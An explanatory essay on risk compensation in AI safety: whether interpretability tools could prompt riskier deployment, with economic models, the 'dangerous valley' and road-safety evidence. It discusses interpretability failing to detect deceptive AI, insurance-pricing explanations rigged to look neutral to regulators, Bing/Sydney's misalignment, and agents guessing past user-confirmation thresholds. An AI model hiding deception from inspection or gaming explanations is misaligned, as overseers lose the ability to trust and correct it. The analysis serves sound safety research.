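# Could better interpretability encourage riskier AI deployment?

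## What is risk compensation, and how could it apply to interpretability?

Risk compensation means taking more risks in response to a safety improvement. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and a cyclist in a helmet may ride faster, which offsets part of the added protection. Economists also call this offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety regulation.

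Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a hospital has refused a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, because nobody there can tell how it arrives at its scores. The vendor then supplies a tool for inspecting the model's workings. The doctors use it and find nothing alarming, so the hospital starts using the model in every ward. The hospital now runs a risk from the model that it didn't run before, even though the model may well be safer than it was when nobody could look inside it. Whether patients are better off depends on how good the model is and how well the doctors did without it.

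Moral hazard, a concept closely related to risk compensation, is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, treat it as the economist's term for risk compensation, but either can occur without the other. A cyclist who rides faster because they are wearing a helmet is compensating for risk, but this isn't moral hazard because the cyclist would bear the injury. A driver who parks carelessly because the insurer will pay shows moral hazard without risk compensation, since insurance doesn't make the car safer.

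Risk compensation leaves open how much of a safety measure's benefit is lost. Risk homeostasis, which Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982, is the much stronger claim that all of it is lost, because people hold to a target level of risk and take more chances until the risk is back where it started.

Crowding out happens when one party's safety work leads another to do less of its own. For example, a developer might shrink its inspection team because a university has released a free tool for inspecting models. The developer is then doing less checking, not using its product more boldly as it would in risk compensation. Either response could keep the accident rate from falling.

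### What interpretability can and cannot show

Interpretability covers methods for finding out how a model produces its outputs, by examining its internal workings or by producing explanations of its decisions. These methods are needed because developers build modern models with a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, and the numbers have no labels explaining what they do.

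Some interpretability methods explain single decisions. A widely used tool called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the changes. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs, so that a loan officer might read that low income took 30 points off an applicant's score and a long credit history added 12. Such a list can expose a model that relies on the wrong input. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a sepsis predictor whose inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so the score partly repeated the physician's own diagnosis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests and then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A ranked list of inputs might have put antibiotics near the top. But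 the list cannot show that the model is right, or even that the explanation accurately describes how the model computed its output. *Transparent AI* (2025), which compares case studies from several industries, reports that LIME and SHAP often gave unstable results, shifted with their own settings, and produced inconsistent outputs on large language models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats an explanation's readability and its faithfulness to the model as independent properties, and cites earlier evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance at the task.

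Other methods study a model's internal representations, the patterns of numerical activity inside the network as it runs. The most ambitious, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse engineer the algorithms that the network learned in training. A researcher might look for a pattern that appears whenever the network processes a false statement, then suppress it and see whether the output changes. If it does, that is evidence that the pattern affects the output and isn't just a by-product. In principle, this can reveal things that the model's answers would not, such as a hidden aim. It is much worse at showing that something is absent. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argued that proving a network contains no machinery for deception looks incredibly hard, since the researcher may have missed it and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of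 the network would be enough. Networks also pack many concepts into overlapping patterns, and the tools for separating them introduce errors. A clean result, meaning a check that finds no fault, therefore deserves less weight than the discovery of a fault. Nanda, an interpretability researcher who once held the opposite view, still wants the methods used as one imperfect signal alongside tests of behaviour.

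### Counting the harm

To say whether a safety improvement has paid off, it helps to split the harm into parts:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × loss per failure

Suppose a bank's model decides 100,000 loans a year and fails badly on one in every 1,000, and each failure costs somebody $20,000. The expected harm from those 100 failures is $2 million a year. If better inspection halves the failure rate, the harm falls to $1 million at the same volume. It returns to $2 million if the bank uses the model to decide 200,000 loans instead. It also returns to $2 million if the bank keeps the same number of loans but moves the model to business lending, where a failure might cost $40,000. This second change is easier to overlook because the number of failures has still halved.

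If the chance of failure falls by a fraction f, total harm returns to its old level once use grows to 1/(1 − f) times what it was. An increase in the harm per failure has the same effect as an increase in use, and the two multiply. For example, if the chance of failure halves, 25% more use and 60% more harm per failure would together cancel the reduction, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.

Most real cases fall somewhere short of cancellation, or beyond it. The offset fraction is the share of the expected safety gain that is lost to changed behaviour:

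offset fraction = (expected fall in harm − observed fall in harm) / expected fall in harm

If engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 20%, and deaths fall by 12%, the offset fraction is 8/20, or 0.4. If deaths do not fall at all, the fraction is 1, the value that risk homeostasis predicts. If deaths rise by 5%, it is 25/20, or 1.25, and the device has backfired. The fraction depends on the accuracy of the forecast, however. If the engineers overestimated the device's effect, the same gap would appear even if nobody changed their behaviour.

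When extra use is the only response and use grows to g times its old level, the two formulas combine to give an offset fraction of (g − 1)(1 − f)/f. The table shows how 40% growth in use affects safety improvements of different sizes.

| Fall in chance of failure | Use at which harm is unchanged | Harm after 40% more use | Offset fraction after 40% more use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times the old level | 26% higher | 3.6 |
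| 50% | 2 times | 30% lower | 0.4 |
| 90% | 10 times | 86% lower | 0.04 |

Riskier behavior can cancel out a small safety improvement much more easily than a large one. The worrying case is therefore an inspection method that removes little of the risk but persuades many buyers.

Only growth in use that the safety improvement caused belongs in g, and AI use is growing fast for many other reasons. The formula also includes the model's failures but not its benefits or the failures of whatever it replaced. A sepsis model that spreads to twice as many hospitals may cause more deaths through its own mistakes and still save lives overall, if doctors were missing more cases without it. An offset fraction above 1 means that harm from the system rose, which is a reason to examine the deployment more closely but not enough on its own to reject it.

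### How inspection could lead to more deployment

In the simplest case, interpretability makes a model safer, and people use it more without anyone making a mistake. Engineers inspect the sepsis model, notice the antibiotics input, remove it and retrain. Each use is now safer, so more uses are worth the risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a similar adjustment with aircraft. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, people would probably not fly, rather than crash constantly. The same reasoning implies that making planes safer led to some crashes, because more people flew. That is a fair trade for people who choose to fly and know the odds. It is less fair when the harm is an externality that falls on people other than those who decide to deploy. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley",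 a middle level of safety at which deployment benefits the developer but is still bad for society.

People can also overestimate the gain in safety. Suppose a developer believes that inspection has halved its model's chance of failure, and so doubles the model's use, expecting harm to stay level. If the true reduction was 10%, harm rises by 80%. Guest and colleagues mention three ways such a mistake could arise: a model may appear well behaved without being so; a method may work on present systems but fail on more capable ones, by which time society has relaxed; and (in a footnote) a developer may fix one danger and assume the others are fixed too. Interpretability may be especially prone to this because understanding a little feels like understanding a lot. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) recalls spending five hours studying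 the mechanisms of small language models and coming away with a mostly unearned sense of insight. Segerie also cites tests that found most saliency map techniques misleading. These techniques produce coloured overlays meant to show which parts of an image drove a decision. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), a technical paper, lists "misplaced confidence in safety tools" among the possible harms of its own approach.

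An explanation can also serve as a certificate, making deployment easier even if nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. When a regulator, a hospital board or a bank's compliance office requires an explanation before it will approve a model, the vendor can remove that obstacle by supplying one. In the case studies behind *Transparent AI*, interpretable models for fraud detection and clinical risk prediction occasionally performed worse than opaque ones but had significant advantages in trust and compliance. A buyer may have good reasons to choose such a model, such as staff being able to question it, but approval has become easier to get without the model becoming more accurate.

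A vendor can also tailor the explanation to the gatekeeper. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes research on insurance pricing and partial dependence plots, a standard chart of how a model's predictions vary with one characteristic. To draw the point for age 20, the software sets every customer's age to 20, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the predicted prices. This creates many impossible customers, such as 20-year-olds with decades of driving experience. The researchers found that a model could make the plot look neutral by giving suitable prices to these impossible customers, while charging real young drivers nearly the same as before. If a regulator accepted such a plot, the model would be used on more customers, each with the same chance of unfair treatment as before. Total harm would rise, with no safety gain to offset it.

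### How the idea entered writing on AI

An early version of this argument concerned robustness, the ability of a model to stay reliable when conditions change. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, Critch (2020) argued that progress in robustness would mostly help companies roll out AI products sooner. The paper rated robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction and comparable disasters, and interpretability 8. The argument works if companies release a product as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, since research then changes only the release date. If they trade reliability off against speed and cost, part of any improvement makes the product safer, and the low score looks too harsh.

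Guest and colleagues described the dangerous valley as a case of risk compensation, and they counted mechanistic interpretability among the kinds of work they had in mind. They still expected such work to be highly beneficial if institutions took precautions. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) presents a more pessimistic version, using the analogy of a rock climber who is certain to fall at some point, so that chalking their hands only means they fall from higher up. Similarly, safety measures let a system grow more powerful before it first fails, so the failure causes more harm. In 2026, papers began to draw directly on the older road-safety literature. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares gains in AI performance to seatbelts that encourage riskier driving, and *Alignment Backfire* (2026) extends Wilde's homeostasis to the alignment of language models. This extension is an analogy,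 since Wilde's theory was about the risk people will accept.

Bhatia and Neuman describe the mechanism in more detail for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as paying a deposit or sending documents on a user's behalf. They propose attaching a remedy to every permission an agent holds, so that if a task breaks down halfway the software can, for instance, release money it had set aside. Before an agent acts, it also estimates how likely the action is to match what the user wanted, and below some threshold it stops and asks. Because users dislike being asked, a developer who knows that the software will quietly undo most errors may lower the threshold, and the agent will then guess more often and fail more often. In the harm formula, undoing errors reduces the loss per failure, but lowering the threshold raises the chance of failure.

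This may matter little for a pending payment, but an agent tuned to guess freely could also guess on steps that cannot be undone, such as forfeiting a deposit or sending a private email that the wrong person then reads. Bhatia and Neuman call this moral hazard because the developer gains a smoother product while others bear the harm from its errors. They would keep the rollback but penalise an agent with a permanent mark on its record each time the software has to reverse its work, much as aviation safety programmes log near misses. They present the moral hazard as a hypothesis and have not measured it in working agent systems.

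## When can a safer system cause more harm in total?

If a safety tool halves a system's chance of failure and people then use the system twice as much, total harm stays the same. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell built a small model of why people would use a system more once it is safer, and how much more. The model concerns an AI catastrophe that would wipe out humanity, but the algebra applies to any product with one fixed bad outcome and a benefit that grows with use.

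### A developer that chooses its own risk

In the model, people outside an AI lab first do some amount of safety work, S. The lab can then react to this work when it chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely the lab deploys it. The lab does no safety work of its own, so crowding out isn't confused with risk compensation.

The system then either causes the catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is

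P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. With no deployment, C is 0 and survival is certain. More capability lowers P and more safety work raises it. Only the ratio matters, so a lab with twice the safety work behind it can deploy twice as much at the same risk.

Trammell gives the catastrophe a value of 0 to the lab and survival a value of C + k. C is the level of capability or deployment, scaled so that each additional unit makes the lab one unit better off. The constant k is how much better the lab thinks life without AI would be than the catastrophe. People who are content with the world as it is have a large k. Someone with a k of 0 thinks life without AI is no better than being wiped out, and someone with a negative k thinks it is worse.

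The lab picks the C that gives the highest expected value:

expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability makes survival more rewarding but also less likely. To find where the two effects balance, take the derivative with respect to C and set it to zero:

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The first factor is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives C = S − k. (If S is smaller than k, the best choice is not to deploy at all.) Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives

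P = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−1 + k/S)

When k is 0, the last term vanishes and P is always about 0.37. Safety work makes no difference to survival, because the lab uses all of the added safety to increase capability. The offset fraction is exactly 1, as in risk homeostasis, although this lab is not aiming for a target level of risk.

When k is above 0, which Trammell considers the more typical case, k/S shrinks as S grows and survival becomes less likely, so safety work backfires. It helps only when k is below 0, meaning the lab thinks life without AI is worse than death. Such a lab takes large risks even when safety is poor, so better safety increases its risk-taking by less. With k = −1, raising S from 1 to 4 lifts the chance of survival from 0.14 to 0.29, which is still very low.

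When k = 1, a lab with S = 1 deploys nothing and survival is certain. With S = 2, it chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 0.61. With S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 0.47. If the lab had stayed at C = 1 when safety work doubled from 2 to 4, the chance of survival would have risen to 0.78. The expected fall in risk was 17 percentage points, but risk actually rose by 13, so the offset fraction is about 1.8.

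The lab triples its capability, C, when safety work, S, doubles. Doubling S halves the proportional loss of survival from each extra unit of capability, so the total value of survival, C + k, must double from 2 to 4 to restore the balance. Because k is fixed at 1, C has to rise from 1 to 3.

Trammell also explains this with vegetables. A government that wants people to eat more potatoes should not pay for better carrot farming, since that makes carrots cheaper and shoppers may switch to them. Here potatoes stand for survival and carrots for capability. Safety work is like better carrot farming because it reduces the risk to survival that comes with more capability, so people may pursue more of it.

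### What happens when capability has a ceiling

In this version the lab can always gain more by deploying more, but real products run out of customers and uses. If C cannot go above 3, the lab behaves as before until S reaches 4. After that it cannot increase C, so all further safety work improves survival. The table compares the two versions for k = 1.

| Safety work, S | C chosen, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | C chosen, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
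|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the ceiling, the chance of survival falls and then rises as safety work (S) increases. It is lowest at S = 4, where the lab first deploys everything it can, and doesn't return to its S = 2 level of 0.61 until S = 6.

Trammell gives the example of aircraft. The first safety improvements led to more crashes because they got people to start flying. Once flying was widespread, further improvements made each flight much safer. Airlines had little reason to give up that safety, because flying recklessly would only make tickets slightly cheaper and save passengers the few minutes spent on the safety video. The example doesn't quite match the model, since total crashes also depend on the number of flights.

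The result therefore depends heavily on restraint, the gap between how far a developer would deploy if safety were no concern and how far it deploys now. Trammell uses heroin as an example of great restraint. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, yet far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so dangerous. If chemists made it as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular and kill more people than alcohol does. A developer that already deploys everything it can sell is showing no restraint, so a safety improvement makes its product safer without increasing deployment. Trammell guessed in 2024 that AI developers were showing little restraint, but that they would show more if systems became both very valuable and very dangerous.

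### When the developer is wrong about safety

So far we have assumed that the lab knows its true risk. Misjudging that risk does not always make compensation worse. A lab with k = 1 that always believes it is twice as safe as it is will choose C = 2S − 1. Its chance of survival is 0.22 at S = 2, compared with 0.61 for an accurate lab, and 0.17 at S = 4. The error puts the lab in more danger at every level of S, but more safety work lowers its chance of survival with or without the error.

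The damage comes from overrating the improvement itself. Suppose again that S = 2 and an accurate lab has chosen C = 1. An interpretability tool then produces a clean result, and the lab concludes that S has risen to 4 when it is still 2. The lab raises C to 3, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. If S had really risen to 4, survival would have fallen only to 0.47. In this example, false assurance lowers survival by more than twice as much as compensating for a real improvement does.

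Conversely, if S rises from 2 to 4 and the lab doesn't notice, it stays at C = 1 and survival rises to 0.78. This is hard to arrange in practice, since a lab usually has to know about a technique to use it. Survival can also rise when a lab learns that it was too optimistic. If it believes S is 4 when S is 2, it chooses C = 3. If an inspection then exposes a hidden fault and the lab corrects its estimate, it returns to C = 1, and survival rises from 0.22 to 0.61 even before anyone repairs the fault.

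Interpretability can therefore change S itself or the lab's belief about S. Engineers who use it to remove a fault raise S, which encourages the lab to compensate by taking more risk. Researchers who use it to measure risk change the lab's belief, and whether that helps depends on whether the lab was too confident or too cautious to begin with.

### Why delay matters

In the model, the lab reacts at once, but actual developers need time to build a more capable system, sign up customers and get legal approval. Until they do, the safety improvement brings only benefits. In the worked example, survival is 0.78 during this period and later falls to 0.47. The delay also makes compensation hard to detect. A researcher who publishes a safety technique and sees no change in deployment the next month has learned very little about its eventual effect.

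Delay can also allow more safety work to accumulate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Safety findings protect every later model, so earlier findings reduce risk for longer. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Doing safety research first and then following the same development path lowers the chance to 8%, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The figures are calibrated to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

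A safety improvement could shorten this delay. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, a forum essay, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can see from those they can't. If leaders hold back a system until the visible problems are solved, then solving one brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the hidden ones. On this view, exposing a hidden problem is almost as good as solving it. Interpretability could either repair a known fault or reveal one that nobody suspected.

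There are two good replies. The essay acknowledges the first, which it attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano: work on a visible problem can be a prerequisite for work on a hidden one. Second, several commenters doubted that leaders would wait for the visible problems to be solved, in which case solving them would not bring deployment forward.

### Which assumptions do the work

Safety work can backfire even when the lab is rational. With k = 1, the expected value of the lab's best choice, by its own standards, rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.2 at S = 2 and 1.9 at S = 4. Backfiring also doesn't depend on the exact survival formula. Trammell shows that with P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, the probability of survival stays at two thirds however much safety work is done.

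The increase in harm depends on safety work protecting powerful systems as well as modest ones. Suppose the lab at S = 2 and C = 1 gets a tool that raises survival at C = 1 from 0.61 to 0.90 but does nothing for more capable systems. The lab's expected value at C = 1 rises to 1.8, while a more capable system would still be worth at most 1.2 to it. The lab therefore stays at C = 1, and the whole improvement goes into survival. An inspection method that works on today's models and visibly fails on stronger ones would be like this tool. If it failed on stronger models without anyone noticing, it would produce the false assurance described above.

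The model also assumes that not deploying is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop a similar assumption about technology in general. If some dangerous technology already exists, standing still is risky too, and progress can reduce the danger by bringing solutions sooner. Progress also makes people richer and so willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the least risky rate of technological growth is typically above zero. Similarly, an AI deployment could add risk of its own and still lower the total, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic, but the survival formula can't represent this possibility.

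And the model contains only one lab, so it leaves out rivals who might respond to each other.

Even where the model's assumptions hold, a lower chance of survival can be worth accepting. If everyone shared the lab's values, they would all prefer the outcome at S = 4 to the one at S = 1. The harm comes from the lab deciding for people who have more to lose. Suppose the public gets the same benefits from AI but values life without it at 10, while the lab values it at 1. As S increases from 1 to 2 to 4, the lab's expected value rises, but the public's falls from 10 to 6.7 to 6.1.

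### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues' dangerous valley arises entirely from this difference. When a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer won't deploy it, because the developer would suffer in the disaster too. When a system is very safe, deployment is good for everyone. In between, the developer deploys because its own share of the possible loss is small enough, even though the total loss is still too large for society.

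For example, a developer might gain 10 from deploying a system and lose 100 in a disaster. Its expected result is 10 − 100p, where p is the chance of disaster, so it deploys once p is below 10%. Society as a whole gains 20 but would lose 10,000. Its expected result is 20 − 10,000p, which is positive only when p is below 0.2%. The valley is the range from 0.2% to 10%, where the developer deploys even though society's expected result is negative.

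At first the chance of disaster is 20%. The developer would lose 10 on average by deploying the system, so it keeps it in the laboratory, and society neither gains nor loses. Then a new inspection tool helps engineers cut the chance to 5%. The developer would now gain 5 on average, so it deploys, and society loses 480 on average. The tool worked as its makers promised, and nobody misread the result. But for society to break even, engineers would have had to cut the chance a hundredfold, to 0.2%, rather than fourfold.

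If the system had started at 8%, the developer would have deployed it even without the tool, at an expected loss to society of 780. The same tool would have cut the chance by a factor of four, to 2%, and reduced that loss to 180. This model also supports the earlier point about restraint, that the tool backfires when the danger was what kept the system off the market.

In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" that systems pass through as their alignment improves. A poorly aligned system, meaning one that doesn't do what its developer intended, isn't worth deploying. With better alignment, it becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and before anyone knows how it works. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The owner's personal risk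 is tiny, but across eight billion people the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. If many developers took similar bets, Krueger thinks, we would probably all die very quickly.

This valley can also occur before deployment. Guest and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous during training, so a safety improvement could lead a developer to start a training run it would otherwise have avoided. A regulator, other researchers or the public might also drop their objections at the same middling level of safety.

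The valley is a weaker claim than Trammell's result in that it requires an externality, so it would disappear if the developer bore all of society's gains and losses. But it is also stronger in one respect, because it doesn't require unlimited gains or a smooth response. It can arise from a single yes-or-no decision, which makes it a closer match for the choices a hospital board or release committee faces.

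### Does safety only postpone the fall?

A third argument does not require anyone to choose more risk. It comes from the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, whose paper *AI Safety* introduced the doomed rock climber. They expect AI to grow more powerful with time whether or not the developer reacts to a safety measure.

Their argument has four premises. Some safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the outcome to be. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure. And people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers treat this as a puzzle, since the conclusion is implausible but the reasoning seems sound, and they invite readers to find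 the faulty premise.

They exempt many ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels, and a maintenance checklist doesn't obviously make future aircraft more harmful. They concede that checklists may have contributed to bigger planes and so to worse crashes, but they think the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh this harm.

They first consider the optimistic reply that safety might improve faster than danger grows, and they count interpretable AI among the optimistic approaches. They answer that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches, which limits its reliability. They add that precision gets harder as the target shrinks, whereas doing damage takes no precision. If AI helps with safety, its protective and destructive abilities might grow together, but any temporary lead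 in destructive ability could then be disastrous, and more so the later it happens.

Another reply, which they call holism, is to look beyond the first failure, since people may learn from an accident, for example. Guest and colleagues describe a small case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which in 2023 behaved so badly that it drew wide attention to alignment problems while doing little harm. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make it less blatantly misaligned, and Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, likewise proposes using accidents to win a ban on more powerful AI. But this kind of learning partly supports the argument against safety, because safety measures would prevent the small early accidents that people learn from.

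The holist reply is stronger when nobody learns from the first disaster. *AI Safety* imagines a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Doing so makes the first successful attack much bigger, but it is obviously still right, because the town and city are lost either way. The philosophers answer that an AI catastrophe isn't certain, and that an early disaster might prompt defences that prevent a later one. That is possible, but the argument then depends heavily on the first failure changing what happens next. A climber who falls from four feet stops climbing, but an early AI accident limits later harm only if people respond by stopping, slowing down or protecting themselves. If they carry on, withholding safety measures adds a smaller disaster to the larger one.

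The last reply is mitigation, which means reducing the harm a failure causes. The philosophers accept ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but they expect mitigation to face the same limits on reliability, and they worry that it too could delay failure until AI is more powerful. They allow an exception for handles fixed to the rock face. Handles help the climber get higher, but they also give her something to grab when she slips, so the expected injury could be smaller despite the greater height.

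They focus less on measures that stop the climb. A commenter in the forum thread *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* objected that pausing or halting AI development is the central safety proposal, and that the climbing example fits it very poorly. The objection is fair for a lasting halt, because the third premise fails if AI is kept from becoming more powerful.

The argument also fails if safety grows faster than power. Suppose that without a safety measure, failure is certain and would cause 100 units of harm, while with it, failure has a 30% chance and would cause 200. The expected harm drops from 100 to 60, even though a failure would be twice as bad. The philosophers' best reply is that a modest chance of failure, repeated for long enough, becomes a near certainty. A constant 1% chance each year amounts to a 63% chance over a century, so the annual chance has to keep falling to avoid this.

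How fast the chance of failure must fall to limit the total expected harm depends on how quickly the damage grows. Say the first generation of a system has a 10% chance of failure with a loss of 100, and the loss doubles with each generation. If the chance halves each time, the chance of ever failing stays below 20%, but each generation still adds roughly 10 units of expected harm, and the total grows without limit. If the chance falls to a third each time, the additions shrink from 10 to 6.7 to 4.4, and the total never exceeds 30. If the damage has a maximum, halving the chance is enough once the damage reaches it. The philosophers doubt that there is an obvious maximum, since an AI might do worse things to people than kill them.

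Whether real safety research can keep up with such a schedule is an empirical question. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the monthly limit without any safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. With all the lab's computing power devoted to safety, this would take about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months allowed for development. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, it would take more than 34 months, and the lab would miss either the risk limit or the deadline.

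## Do people take more risks when they are better protected?

The lab in Trammell's model takes more risk when its system becomes safer. Researchers have looked for the same response in people, mainly on roads, where governments keep detailed crash records and manufacturers introduce safety devices one at a time. They have found it in several settings, but estimates of how much of the safety benefit it offsets range from almost none to all.

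### Antilock brakes

The best-designed test compared taxis with and without antilock brakes in a Munich fleet in the 1980s. These brakes stop a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can keep steering on a slippery road. The cars were otherwise identical, and Aschenbrenner and Biehl assigned drivers to them at random so that cautious drivers wouldn't all end up in the safer ones. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, studied driving style in 1985 and 1986, and published the results in 1994 as *Improved safety through improved technical measures*.

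The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Their drivers also went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and caused more near-collisions, according to a review of the evidence by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre.

An earlier analysis of crash data had predicted that antilock brakes on every German car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. If a similar reduction was expected for the taxis, the offset fraction for the number of crashes was about 1. Total harm may still have fallen, since Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented. But in another year of records from the same taxi company, Aschenbrenner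 and Biehl found no difference in severity either. Taxi drivers also earn more by getting around quickly, so they may respond more strongly to better brakes than commuters do.

For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the route between Oslo and its airport. Drivers with antilock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers without them, which is about 13 metres closer at 80 km/h. The researchers found less added risk-taking with airbags, perhaps because a driver can feel better brakes at every hard stop, whereas an airbag does nothing until a crash. However, the researchers did not assign drivers to cars, so bolder drivers may have favoured the taxis with better brakes.

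Safety equipment can increase some kinds of crash without making drivers more reckless. Evans, who worked at General Motors, compared the 1991 versions of seven of its models, which had ordinary brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had antilock brakes. On wet roads in five US states, the newer cars were 32% less likely to hit the car in front, but other cars were 30% more likely to hit them from behind. The most likely reason is that a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react.

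### Airbags

Most early tests of risk compensation, including Peltzman's, used crash totals for a country, state or city. Such totals don't show which drivers had the safety equipment. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) used a survey and state accident records to follow 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Airbags were still optional then, and 271 of the drivers switched to a car with one.

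The people who bought airbags and antilock brakes tended to be more safety-conscious drivers, who would have had fewer serious accidents anyway. To separate the effect of the devices from the effect of who bought them, Winston and colleagues modelled purchases and accidents together. They used factors that should make someone more likely to buy a device without directly changing their chance of an accident, such as an insurance discount. They found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

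The sample is too small to support this. It contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The best estimate is that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by 20%, but the standard error is 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 69% fall to a 29% rise. Winston and colleagues compare their estimate with an official forecast of up to 40%, which gives an offset fraction of 0.5. Given the uncertainty, that fraction could be anywhere from −0.7, which would mean that drivers became more careful, to 1.7. Elsewhere, the paper gives the forecast as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Using the 20% forecast makes the offset fraction 0.

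They also had no measurements of speed or following distance. Because the expected benefit hadn't appeared, they inferred that people were driving more aggressively, and they cited other studies in which drivers with these devices did.

### Stability control

Electronic stability control detects when a car is leaving its intended path and brakes individual wheels to bring it back. It does nothing in ordinary driving, so if people compensate mainly for protection they can feel, they should compensate little for this system. Crash comparisons fit that prediction. A US Department of Transportation summary (2013) uses ten years of fatal crashes to compare car models before and after they gained the system. The system cut the risk of involvement in a fatal crash by 33%, and by 49% for crashes involving a single vehicle. In the studies Evans cites of antilock brakes in use, the overall reductions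 are at most 9%, though those figures include minor crashes.

Stability control isn't entirely invisible to drivers, though. Among Canadian owners of cars with the system, 63% knew they had it, and nearly a quarter of those who knew said it had permanently changed their driving. In a separate survey of 2,000 drivers, people reported driving more carelessly when they believed their car had stability control. More than 35% wrongly believed that it did. Their assurance was false, so any extra risk they took came with no added protection.

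The safety benefit of electronic stability control may also be smaller than it looks. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) found reported reductions of 38 to 75% in the main types of crash that the system should prevent, but the results varied with the method. *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2023) checked such estimates against US death rates from 1991 to 2021. The national figures were consistent with at most two thirds of the expected benefit for rollovers and showed no benefit for single-vehicle crashes.

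If the earlier estimates are taken as the expected gain, the offset fraction is at least a third for rollovers and about 1 for single-vehicle crashes. But these fractions cannot be attributed to behaviour alone, because the earlier estimates came from real drivers, who may already have changed how they drove, and careful people may have bought the equipped cars first.

### Drivers who stop paying attention

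Drivers can also take more risk by watching the road less. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep a set gap behind the car ahead. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid describes a 1995 simulator experiment by Nilsson in which drivers approached a stationary queue that the system could not detect. Drivers using adaptive cruise control reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it, although they had been told about its limits.

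In a 1997 study by Stanton and colleagues, the system failed without warning and four of the twelve drivers hit the car in front. Until then they had driven at the same speeds and distances as without the system, so measuring only speed and distance would have shown no compensation.

Rudin-Brown and Parker tested 18 drivers on a closed track in 2004 and asked them to press the brake whenever the brake lights of the car in front came on. When they used adaptive cruise control, the drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often, and the effect was strongest in thrill-seekers.

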